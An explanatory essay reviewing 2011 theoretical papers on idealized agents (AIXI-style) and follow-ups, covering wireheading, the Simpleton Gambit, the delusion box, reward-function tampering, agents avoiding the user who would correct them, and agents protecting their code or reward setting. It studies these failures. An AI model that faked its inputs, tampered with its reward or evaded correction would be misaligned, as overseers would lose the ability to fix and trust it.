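# The AGI-11 papers on value learning, wireheading and self-modification by Dewey, Ring and Orseau

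## The 2011 conference and the model of an agent that the papers share

Three short theoretical papers from August 2011 are about how an ideally intelligent machine could pursue exactly the goal its designers gave it and still defeat their purpose. All three appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), the proceedings of the fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-11). Artificial general intelligence is AI that can handle the whole range of problems people can. The papers study an idealized form of it, an agent with unlimited computing power. An agent is a program that chooses actions and receives observations in return.

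In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris and Mark Ring of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA asked whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would do so to its own detriment. Their test case, the Simpleton Gambit, offers the agent lasting bliss in exchange for its intelligence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered agents that can falsify their own inputs using an imaginary device they named the delusion box. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that a powerful agent whose goal is reward will often work against the aims of the people who control the reward. He proposed a "value learner" that treats its experience as evidence about what to value.

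All three papers start from the same mathematical agent, and much of their argument comes from changing one part of it, the utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how good it is. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later treated reward, knowledge-seeking and value learning as alternative utility functions within a single framework, which is probably the clearest reason to read the 2011 papers together. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* had already cited Dewey together with Ring and Orseau for the claim that a reward-maximizing agent may hijack its own reward function.

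### Wireheading before 2011

That kind of hijacking is usually called "wireheading", a name that comes from an experiment on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner described rats that could press a lever to send a small current through an electrode into a reward area of their brains. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. In AI, "wireheading" means getting a high reward or utility reading by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what the designers wanted to measure.

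A machine does not have to be very clever to do this. Yampolskiy's example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating just by searching for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. To do this, it needed only write access to the records behind the ratings. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, cautions that the parallel between "wireheading" and the rats is exact only for agents that have a reward signal.

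Before AGI-11, the debate had been mostly informal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves and to protect both their utility functions and their means of measuring utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent, would seize control of its reward channel. Hutter, however, had guessed that AIXI would probably resist hacking its own feedback if doing so was unlikely to help it survive.

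### The conference

Google hosted AGI-11 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011, and more than 200 people attended. The organizers accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. Orseau and Ring's two papers open the proceedings and are ten pages each. Dewey's is one of the short papers and is six pages long.

According to AGI-11's *Prizes* (2011), Orseau and Ring won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their two papers. The citation praises them for helping to close the gap between the abstract theory of general intelligence and the practical work of building such systems and embedding them in the world, but does not mention danger. The organizers also gave twelve student prizes covering travel and registration, including one to Tom Everitt of Stockholm University, who later wrote several of the main follow-ups to these papers.

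Dewey came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a San Francisco non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he started from the dangers of AI. He wrote afterwards that most people at the conference had understood his basic argument that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly and that researchers should look for other frameworks. But almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or that anyone could solve it. Some told him that they wanted to solve the riddle of intelligence and did not care what the machines did. Others asked why anyone would want to control a general AI instead of letting it do as it liked. Someone gave the more technical reply that their own system had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness. This reply is weak because all of those signals still have to reach the part of the system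 that makes decisions, and an agent that can tamper with one of them can presumably tamper with several.

### Histories, priors and values

In the model that the papers share, the agent takes an action at each time step and the environment returns an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations so far is the interaction history, written h. The environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent does not know which program it is facing and can only rule out programs that are inconsistent with h. A program is consistent with h if, given the actions in h, it would have produced exactly the observations in h.

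A toy case makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose an agent can either press a button or wait, and all it can observe is whether a lamp is lit. It considers three candidate environments:

- Dead lamp: the lamp stays dark whatever the agent does.
- Wired lamp: the lamp lights when the agent presses and is dark when it waits.
- Constant lamp: the lamp is lit whatever the agent does.

Before its first action, the agent gives each candidate a positive weight, its prior, written ρ. Let the dead lamp have weight 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. In the papers, ρ(h) is the total weight of all the environments still consistent with history h. At the start this is 1. If the agent presses and the lamp lights, the dead lamp is ruled out and ρ(h) falls to 1/2. The agent calculates the probability of an observation as the share of the remaining weight that belongs to environments that would produce it.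 Before the first press, it expects light with probability 1/2.

The utility function u assigns every history a number, normally between 0 and 1. The horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the utility of a future step k counts for an agent deciding at step t. Its values must add up to a finite total, since otherwise two different plans could both have infinite value and the agent could not choose between them. A simple horizon function gives full weight to a fixed number of upcoming steps and none to anything later.

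These pieces combine in two equations, in which ha means the history h followed by action a, hao means the same followed by observation o, and |h| is the length of h:

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

In the first equation, the value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. In the second, the value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, each weighted by its probability. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches through every possible future until the horizon function cuts it off. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

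Suppose each step with the lamp lit is worth 1 and only two steps count. If the agent presses, there is a 1/2 chance that the lamp lights, in which case a second press is certain to light it again and the total is 2. Otherwise the lamp must be dead and the total is 0. Pressing therefore has an expected value of 1. If the agent waits, there is a 1/4 chance that the lamp lights, which shows that it is the constant lamp and again gives a total of 2. There is a 3/4 chance that it stays dark, in which case the probability that it is the wired lamp becomes 1/3 and a press has an expected value of 1/3. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the agent presses.

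AIXI is this agent with a particular utility and prior. Its utility is a reward number that arrives as part of each observation, and its prior gives a program of length n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. Simple environments therefore start with much more weight than complex ones. A ten-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. The weights in the lamp example correspond to programs of one, two and two bits. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, arrived at this design by combining sequential decision theory, which solves the agent's problem when the true probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when they are not.

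No computer could run AIXI, because its prior ranges over all programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Orseau and Ring accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. The choice also strengthens their results, since nobody can blame an ideal agent's bad behavior on a lack of intelligence.

Dewey uses the same model with different notation, a fixed lifespan instead of the horizon function, and an unspecified probability distribution instead of AIXI's simplicity prior. AIXI's equation assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. Dewey's one substantive change is to make the agent predict its own future decisions as it predicts everything else, because in the real world something may damage or alter it before it makes them.

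### Four agents

Orseau and Ring keep the equations as they are and fill in the utility and horizon functions in four ways.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* splits each observation into two parts, a reward between 0 and 1 and the rest. Its utility is the latest reward, unmodified, and it gives every step equal weight up to a fixed number of steps ahead. AIXI is an agent of this type.

The *goal-seeking agent* has a built-in test. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations pass the test and 0 at every other step, and it can reach its goal only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent prefers short routes. The test can be as complex as the designer likes and needs no special signal from outside, but it can check only the agent's observations. If the designer wants a full warehouse, for example, the agent's goal in this model is to receive the observations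 that a full warehouse would produce.

The *prediction-seeking agent* always guesses the observation that is most probable given its prior and its history. It gets utility 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and it has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* has the utility function u(h) = −ρ(h), which is minus the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with its history. Utility rises whenever an observation eliminates candidates, and eliminating a probable candidate raises it most. The horizon function counts a single step some fixed distance ahead, so what matters to this agent is how much it will know by then. (Strictly, a negative number falls outside the range the papers set for utilities. Adding 1 repairs this and changes no decision.)

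In the lamp example, all three environments survive at the start and the knowledge-seeker's utility is −1. Suppose its horizon function counts only the next step. If it presses, light eliminates the dead lamp and darkness eliminates the other two. Either observation removes half the weight and raises its utility to −1/2. If it waits, there is a 1/4 chance of light, which leaves only the constant lamp and a utility of −1/4, and a 3/4 chance of darkness, which eliminates only the constant lamp and leaves a utility of −3/4. The expected utility of waiting is therefore −5/8, which is lower than −1/2, so the agent presses. If the lamp lights, a second press would teach the agent nothing, because the wired lamp and the constant lamp would both light again. Waiting would distinguish them and raise its utility to −1/4, so it waits.

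A prediction-seeker with the same beliefs that also looked one step ahead would have waited at the start, because it could then guess "dark" and be right three times in four. If it pressed, it could expect to be right only half the time. A reinforcement-learning agent that received reward from the light would press, and would keep pressing once the lamp had lit. The agents have the same beliefs and behave differently only because their utility functions differ.

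For each of the four agents, Orseau and Ring also define a twin that already knows the true environment and serves as a benchmark. A learning agent counts as asymptotically optimal if the fraction of its choices that are mistakes by the twin's standard shrinks toward zero. The twin uses its knowledge only to work out the consequences of its actions. The prediction-seeker's twin must still make its guesses from the original prior, since otherwise it would never be wrong and the comparison would be pointless.

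The two papers mostly argue from these definitions in "statements" backed by "arguments", and Orseau and Ring say that full proofs would take much more formalism and space. They challenge an assumption of the standard model that they call unrealistic, namely that the agent sits outside its environment. The environment can send the agent observations but cannot read or change the code that makes its decisions. A real machine is a physical object in the world it acts on, and its program is stored there too. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* begins to remove the assumption by letting the agent replace its own program.

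## Agents that can rewrite their own code

A program that the agent can rewrite has to be part of the physical world, where nothing has an ideal agent's computing power. Orseau and Ring therefore split the agent in two. One part is an imaginary executor that finishes any computation instantly, even an infinite one. The other is the code it runs, perhaps tens of kilobytes of text, which exists in the real world and can change.

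At each step, the executor runs the current code on the interaction history. The output is a pair ⟨a, c⟩, where a is an ordinary action and c is the code that the executor will run at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself outputs its current code again. If the code produces no valid output or never halts, the executor takes a default action and leaves the code unchanged.

This requires one change to the equations of the shared model, because an agent that may have replaced its code cannot count on choosing the best action later. The initial code therefore works out what the new code would do:

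vₜ(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ stands for hao, and c(h′) is the pair that the new code would output after h′. The functions u, ρ and w belong to the agent's current code. So an agent considering whether to give itself a new goal predicts how its successor would behave and scores that behavior by its current goal.

In the lamp example, suppose the agent has pressed the button, the lamp has lit, and each lit step is worth 1. The wired lamp and the constant lamp are now equally likely. The agent considers new code that values darkness and always waits. Although the new code would assign a high value to a dark lamp, the agent evaluates the change with its current utility function. By that function, waiting earns 1/2 per step on average and pressing earns 1, so the agent keeps its code.

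In Statement 1, Orseau and Ring generalize this by claiming that the self-modifying agent is optimal with respect to its own beliefs, utility function and horizon. If a better program existed and was short enough for the agent to consider, the agent would predict the improvement and switch. It could also work out what the better program would do next and do the same, so it may never need to change its code. If a very simple program were best, imitating it would be safer than becoming it, because the agent might be wrong about its environment. Orseau and Ring admit that Statement 1 is nearly true by definition, since the agent explicitly picks whatever it expects to be best.

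### The Simpleton Gambit

Imitation is no longer a substitute for self-modification once the environment can read the agent's code. In the second half of the paper, the environment receives the new code as part of the agent's action, so it can respond to the code as well as to the agent's behavior. The environment still cannot write to the code.

Orseau and Ring introduce the resulting dilemma with a story. A famous scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you "as intelligent as a stone", with a small chance of going wrong. In the formal version, the agent must replace its code with a program that takes action 0 at every step. If the offer is genuine, the agent then receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

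Whether a reinforcement-learning agent accepts the offer depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the offer being genuine, which is the weight of the environment where the offer is genuine divided by the total weight of all environments still consistent with the history. Let r be the average reward per step that the agent would receive if it declined a genuine offer. The agent looks m steps ahead.

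- Accepting is worth at least m·p, because the agent earns 1 per step if the offer is genuine and cannot earn less than 0 if it is not.
- Declining is worth at most m·r·p + m·(1 − p), because the agent earns r per step if the offer was genuine and cannot earn more than 1 per step if it was not.

The agent is certain to accept if the first amount is larger than the second. The horizon m cancels, leaving p > rp + 1 − p, which rearranges to:

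p > 1/(2 − r)

An agent whose average without the operation is r = 0.5 accepts if it assigns a probability above two thirds to the offer being genuine. At r = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as r does, because the offer can then add almost nothing.

The bound is cautious because it assumes the worst outcome from accepting a false offer and the best outcome from declining one. If declining instead earns r in every environment and accepting a false offer earns nothing, the agent accepts whenever p is greater than r. This makes little difference for an agent with an average reward of 0.9. An agent with an average of 0.1 would accept at a belief of just over 10%, compared with 53% under the cautious bound.

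Orseau and Ring say that the condition is easy to satisfy unless r is close to 1. This claim is probably the weakest step in their argument. An environment that keeps the promise and one that breaks it can produce identical observations until the agent accepts. As long as they do, no evidence can change the ratio between their weights, so the prior determines it. A simplicity prior may well favor an honest scientist who has kept every earlier promise, because a program needs extra bits to describe a single exception, but the argument does not establish this. It does establish that a reinforcement-learning agent will give up its intelligence if it is confident enough of the reward.

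### Other agents and the standard of optimality

Whether a utility-maximizing agent would accept the Simpleton Gambit depends on its utility function, and Orseau and Ring tailor the offer to each one. The entry on the gambit in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, is therefore too broad in stating that such an agent would accept.

An environment can tempt the goal-seeking agent by making its goal reachable only if it becomes a simpleton. Such an environment may not exist for every goal. When one does, the agent first tries to reach the goal without changing its code. Each failure rules out the environments in which that attempt would have worked, and the agent accepts the offer once it assigns more than half of its remaining belief to the offer being genuine. This is the reinforcement-learning threshold with r = 0.

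The knowledge-seeking agent also accepts the operation when the environment produces very simple observations before it and very complex ones afterward. If the agent keeps refusing, it eventually learns nearly everything it can with its code intact, and it can then expect to rule out many more environments only by accepting. It accepts despite the loss of intelligence because its utility depends on what its history rules out, whether or not it is still clever enough to use the information.

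For the prediction-seeking agent, the observations are very complex before the operation and easy to predict after it. The version of this agent that already knows its environment accepts at once. Orseau and Ring could not settle what the learning version would do. It makes at most roughly n mistakes before it predicts as well as possible, where n is the length in bits of the environment's program. By the time it knows enough to recognize the offer, it may already predict well enough not to need it.

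Only the survival agent, which Orseau and Ring add for this purpose, is certain to refuse an offer of maximum utility in exchange for changing its code. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 at every other step, so nobody can genuinely make it that offer.

Orseau and Ring have the impression that sufficiently complex agents accept, while simpler ones are harder to pressure. Their cases could also be explained by where each agent gets its utility. The agents that accept all get it from observations, which the environment supplies and can therefore offer as an incentive. The survival agent gets its utility from its own code, which this environment cannot change.

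The gambit also breaks the usual test of a learning agent, which compares it with an informed twin that must have the same history. A self-modifying agent could pass by turning itself into a simpleton on its first move. Because the new code is part of the action, the twin must become a simpleton too to share that history. Both then take action 0 forever, and the learner never makes another mistake.

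To fix this, Orseau and Ring suggest that the twin should copy the learner's actions but keep its own code, so that the comparison counts everything the learner does after its code changes. By that standard, no reinforcement-learning agent is optimal in all environments. An agent that always refuses the offer misses out on reward where the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may be stuck with no reward where the offer is false. Any irreversible choice with an uncertain outcome would cause the same problem, even without self-modification. Orseau and Ring tried to find a consistent replacement for the old standard and failed.

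### Theorems against self-modification

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent that can choose its own successor will never replace itself, and so will never change its utility function. If the agent preferred a different successor, that successor would have to do strictly better than the original agent after some later history. But the original agent already picks the best available action and successor after every history, so no such history can exist. Hibbard assumes a constant discount rate and an agent that changes only for a strict improvement. He also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and notes that such access is an issue in Orseau and Ring's work, so his result does not necessarily contradict the gambit.

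In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues distinguished three ways an agent could evaluate a change to itself. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement and has no further reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current decision rule will keep choosing its moves. It sees no difference between making the replacement and not making it, and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its altered self would do. It foresees that the replacement would lead to lost games, so it keeps its utility function.

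Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. They proved that every optimal agent of this kind, which they call realistic, makes only essentially harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. This result is stronger than Hibbard's theorem, which shows only that some optimal agent does not modify itself.

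Orseau and Ring's agent meets both conditions and still takes the gambit. Suppose the chess agent's opponent can read its code and promises to resign every game once the agent has become a program that always submits the same move. The agent foresees exactly how stupid it will become, but it also foresees endless wins, which its current utility function rewards. It accepts the change as a new means to the same goal. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent's observations cannot depend on its self-modifications, and an offer to reward a self-modification violates that assumption.

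Foresight still protects the agent against false offers. An ignorant agent would assume that it could keep earning r if the promise was false, so it would accept any offer that it gave a nonzero chance of being true.

The harmlessness theorem also depends on perfect rationality. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined agents that sometimes choose suboptimal actions, have slightly wrong values, model the environment inaccurately or discount the future wrongly. They found that self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an initially aligned agent, even if no scientist offers to modify it.

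### Tampering with a reward function

In a practical system, an agent may gain most by rewriting the program that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) studies this with a small grid world. The designers want the agent to push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. One tile holds the reward for each diamond and another holds the reward for each rock. Stepping on either tile flips its value between +1 and −1. By mistake, the system starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values.

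A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. The remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans using the reward function it has when it makes them. Everitt and colleagues trace this method to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. They list Orseau and Ring's paper among the later discussions of the method.

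This leaves a choice about whether the agent should take future changes to its reward function into account. If it does, it protects its present function, so in the grid world it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward function would control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user can correct it and it collects diamonds. The second design closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. Its indifference to being changed was a defect when the danger was accidental damage, but is an advantage when the reward function is wrong and needs fixing.

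Both designs rely on the reward function being "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails in an example from Everitt and colleagues, where an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. This is a milder and more plausible version of the gambit, since people who can inspect a system do treat it differently depending on what they find.

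### Agents that the environment runs

The executor remained outside the world in the 2011 paper. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed it in two stages. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory, so that the agent only proposes its next program and the environment decides what the program will actually be. They then let the environment carry out the agent's computations too. The agent becomes a pattern in the world, with as much time and memory as the world happens to give it. The value of a series of such patterns π is:

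V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible next pattern πₜ, and γₜ is a discount factor. The formula no longer has separate actions or observations, and it includes no assumption that the agent will choose well later. Only the programmers make a real choice, when they pick the initial pattern π₁ with the highest value from those up to some maximum length.

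Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a small pattern, its "heart", and earns utility for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and if the square is large enough, it may have to detect and avoid threats. Orseau and Ring also show that if environments can contain the agent's code, then for any reinforcement-learning agent, some environment gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

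The older framework has its own difficulty with agents inside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate in a certain sense. AIXI itself is not in that class, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that Orseau and Ring's formulation seems to capture all such problems, but argues that it assumes too little to be clearly useful as a theory of intelligence. The objection is fair, because the equation defines the best initial program but gives no method for finding it.

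Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, asked how an agent in this position could justify rewriting itself. Their agent takes a safe default action unless it has a formal proof that an alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor built the same way, it must prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe successor that uses the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

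Just telling the agent to trust its successors makes things worse. Suppose its goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

One partial solution gives the agent a stack of proof systems, each of which can prove the one below it sound. An agent that starts on the seventh level can justify only seven rewrites. A better solution uses an endless sequence of systems in which each proves the next sound, but only for a restricted class of claims, such as the claim that the AI does not destroy the world before a given time. The agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

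## Agents that can falsify their own inputs

Ring and Orseau begin their argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a robot that is rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything. Its designer wants it to explore, but it soon discovers that driving in circles earns the most reward. The robot's sensors are accurate, and the problem is that the reward is a poor measure of exploration. Most of the paper is about a different failure, in which the agent alters the measurement itself.

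### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces a true observation oᵉ. The box then applies a program d to it, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent writes the program d as part of each action, which is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where aᵉ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. In the lamp example, the agent could replace d with a program that always outputs "lit", whether or not the lamp is lit.

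The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that a box exists as their argument requires. Their statements therefore describe what an agent does with a box it has found, not whether it would find one.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to set its reward to 1 at every step (Statement 1). It does this no later than when its probability that a box exists passes 1/(2 − r). This is the threshold from the Simpleton Gambit, except that r is now the agent's average reward without the box. The condition is much easier to meet here because the agent can use the box for one step, look at the reward and switch the box off again. In the gambit, the only way to check the scientist's promise is to have the operation.

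Judging every change by the current utility function protects an agent from many harmful self-modifications, but not from falsifying its own inputs, because that leaves the utility function unchanged. Ring and Orseau point out that the design of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this either.

The goal-seeking agent fakes the shortest series of observations that passes its test (Statement 2). Its utility halves with every step of delay, so it uses the box if the probability that the box exists is above 2^(f − l), where f is the number of steps needed to fake success and l is the number needed to succeed. If filling a warehouse takes ten steps and faking the sight of a full one takes one step, any probability above 1/512 is enough.

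The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something easy to guess (Statement 3). In Ring and Orseau's argument, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes before it can predict an environment of prior weight ρ. All the environments with a box together have more weight than the true one alone. If their total weight is a thousandth and the true environment's is a millionth, the agent makes about ten mistakes before it is convinced that the box exists and about twenty before it can predict the true environment. It therefore learns to use the box first and then has no reason to learn the rest of the environment.

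The knowledge-seeking agent would learn less by doing this. It already knows what its own program will output, so a faked observation cannot rule out any environment that contains the box, while true observations can rule out many. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently (Statement 4), though it might still try the box to see how it works. They argue this for the version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Strictly, the agent avoids losing information, not altering its observations. It would have no reason to avoid a program that swapped "lit" and "dark", because it could always swap them back.

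Ring and Orseau compare using the delusion box to drug use, and find that the comparison fits the reinforcement-learning agent less well than the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and can still reason and observe the world. The other two have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### When the environment can overwrite the agent

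These agents risk nothing by deluding themselves, because nothing in the world can harm them. Ring and Orseau therefore bring back the executor from their companion paper and let the environment both read and write the agent's code. The agent proposes its next program as a third part of its action. The environment decides which program will run and reports it to the agent alongside the output of the box, which cannot falsify that report.

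For comparison, Ring and Orseau use the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. Understanding its surroundings helps the agent, but only up to a point. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. After enough of these episodes, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless (Statement 5).

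Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 6 that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like the survival agent. They assume that only two programs can ever run, the original and a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. They also assume that the agent can still see its true reward in the rest of its observation, so it loses no information by faking the reward signal. The agent sets its reward to 1 while the original code runs, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton runs. This matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the original code is in place, although Ring and Orseau ignore a one-step lag between the code and the reward. The two agents look equally far ahead, so the same behavior is best for both.

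The zero matters less than it seems to. Suppose the simpleton received a fixed reward s at every step instead. The agent's utility at each step would then be:

s + (1 − s) × (the survival agent's utility)

Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number do not change which plan is best, so the equivalence holds for any fixed s below 1. It fails at s = 1, where the agent is indifferent to whether it survives.

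The result depends more on the restriction to two programs. If any program could run, the agent could replace itself with a one-line program that sets the box to 1 forever. That program would earn as much reward as the original agent unless somebody might interfere with the box and keeping it running took intelligence. So a reward-maximizer with a delusion box has a reason to protect the box's setting, but has a reason to protect its own code only insofar as the setting depends on it. This is still worrying, because an agent that has stopped pursuing its task can do harm if it will fight to keep its reward at 1.

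The other two users of the box face a conflict, because they need to see the world to stay alive but hide it to get their utility. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker might look for a safe state before using the box, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. It might just pursue its real goal if that is safe. For the prediction-seeker, they consider a simpleton that lets the true observations through, which would cause a long run of wrong guesses. The prediction-seeker also has to survive to keep its utility high, but it makes prediction errors whenever it observes a complex world.

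The knowledge-seeker also tries to avoid being overwritten, since a simpleton would learn little. Ring and Orseau nevertheless claim in Statement 7 that it cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Their argument uses a related agent that gets utility 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent has to keep its code to be surprised, but doing so does not guarantee any surprises. A survival agent could stay somewhere safe forever, while the surprise-seeker would have to explore.

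### The case for and against seeking knowledge

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent cannot plant new knowledge in its environment, because it already knows whatever it would plant. He thought, though he was not certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that nobody can fake. It also removes the usual conflict between exploring and using what one has learned, since exploring is the whole goal.

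In the same interview he described a serious flaw in the 2011 agent, which works only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, it may treat noise as information and watch a detuned television forever, and he granted that one could well call this self-delusion. This happens because the agent considers only programs with fixed outputs. It therefore treats a random sequence as a very complicated fixed one, and each flicker rules out more candidate programs.

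Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this by letting the candidate environments be random and changing what counts as knowledge. Their agent maximizes its expected information gain, which measures how far new observations shift its beliefs. If w(ν | h) is the probability it gives environment ν after history h, and h′ is a longer history, the gain is:

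Σ_ν w(ν | h′) · log₂ [ w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) ]

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the first toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the agent gains one bit of information. No later toss can change its beliefs about the coin, so it gains nothing more and turns to something else. Orseau and colleagues showed that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), seeking information gain in deterministic environments is equivalent to seeking high-entropy observations, which is what the older design does.

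In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) compared the designs using small approximations of AIXI and its relatives that run in a web browser. He put a tile that emitted random observations next to the starting point of a ten-by-ten maze. Two older kinds of knowledge-seeker stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the 2013 agent ignored it. In a maze where only a reward dispenser was random, and with the more favorable of two world models, the 2013 agent visited about 99% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps. The older agents visited 87% and 73%, the lower figure partly because the planning algorithm handled that agent's utility function badly.

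Designing an agent to seek knowledge does not answer the other objections. Nobody can fake the agent's knowledge, but in the Simpleton Gambit an environment can still get it to give up its intelligence in exchange for knowledge.

The larger problem is that the agent's design contains nothing that people want, so behaving as designed is not enough. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, presents it as an advantage that the agent needs no teacher and aims "simply" to explore its whole world. But a designer would have no way to make the agent fill a warehouse, and nothing in its utility function would stop it from running harmful experiments on people. Hibbard makes a milder complaint in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialized, and that designers need a remedy that works for many kinds of agent.

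Thorough exploration can also endanger the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, a reinforcement learner certain to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their theorem is about reward-maximizers, and the 2013 knowledge-seeker does avoid traps it can foresee, but it still has to learn which actions are traps. Ring and Orseau's conclusion seems too strong. They found a utility function that resists one kind of cheating. This resistance is useful in part of an agent, but it is a poor reason to make that function the agent's only goal.

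### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard bases his own remedy on how people avoid deluding themselves. For example, his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than what he sees, so he wants to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them less accurate. An agent could work the same way if it computed its utility in two steps.

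1. It learns a model of the environment, the single program q that best explains its history. This is the q with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the history h.
2. It computes utility from the states of the world inside the model. Because it cannot be sure of those states, it averages over them: u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), where z is a possible history of the model's internal states.

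During a training period, the agent has a separate utility function that makes it learn the model. It then switches to the utility function its designers care about.

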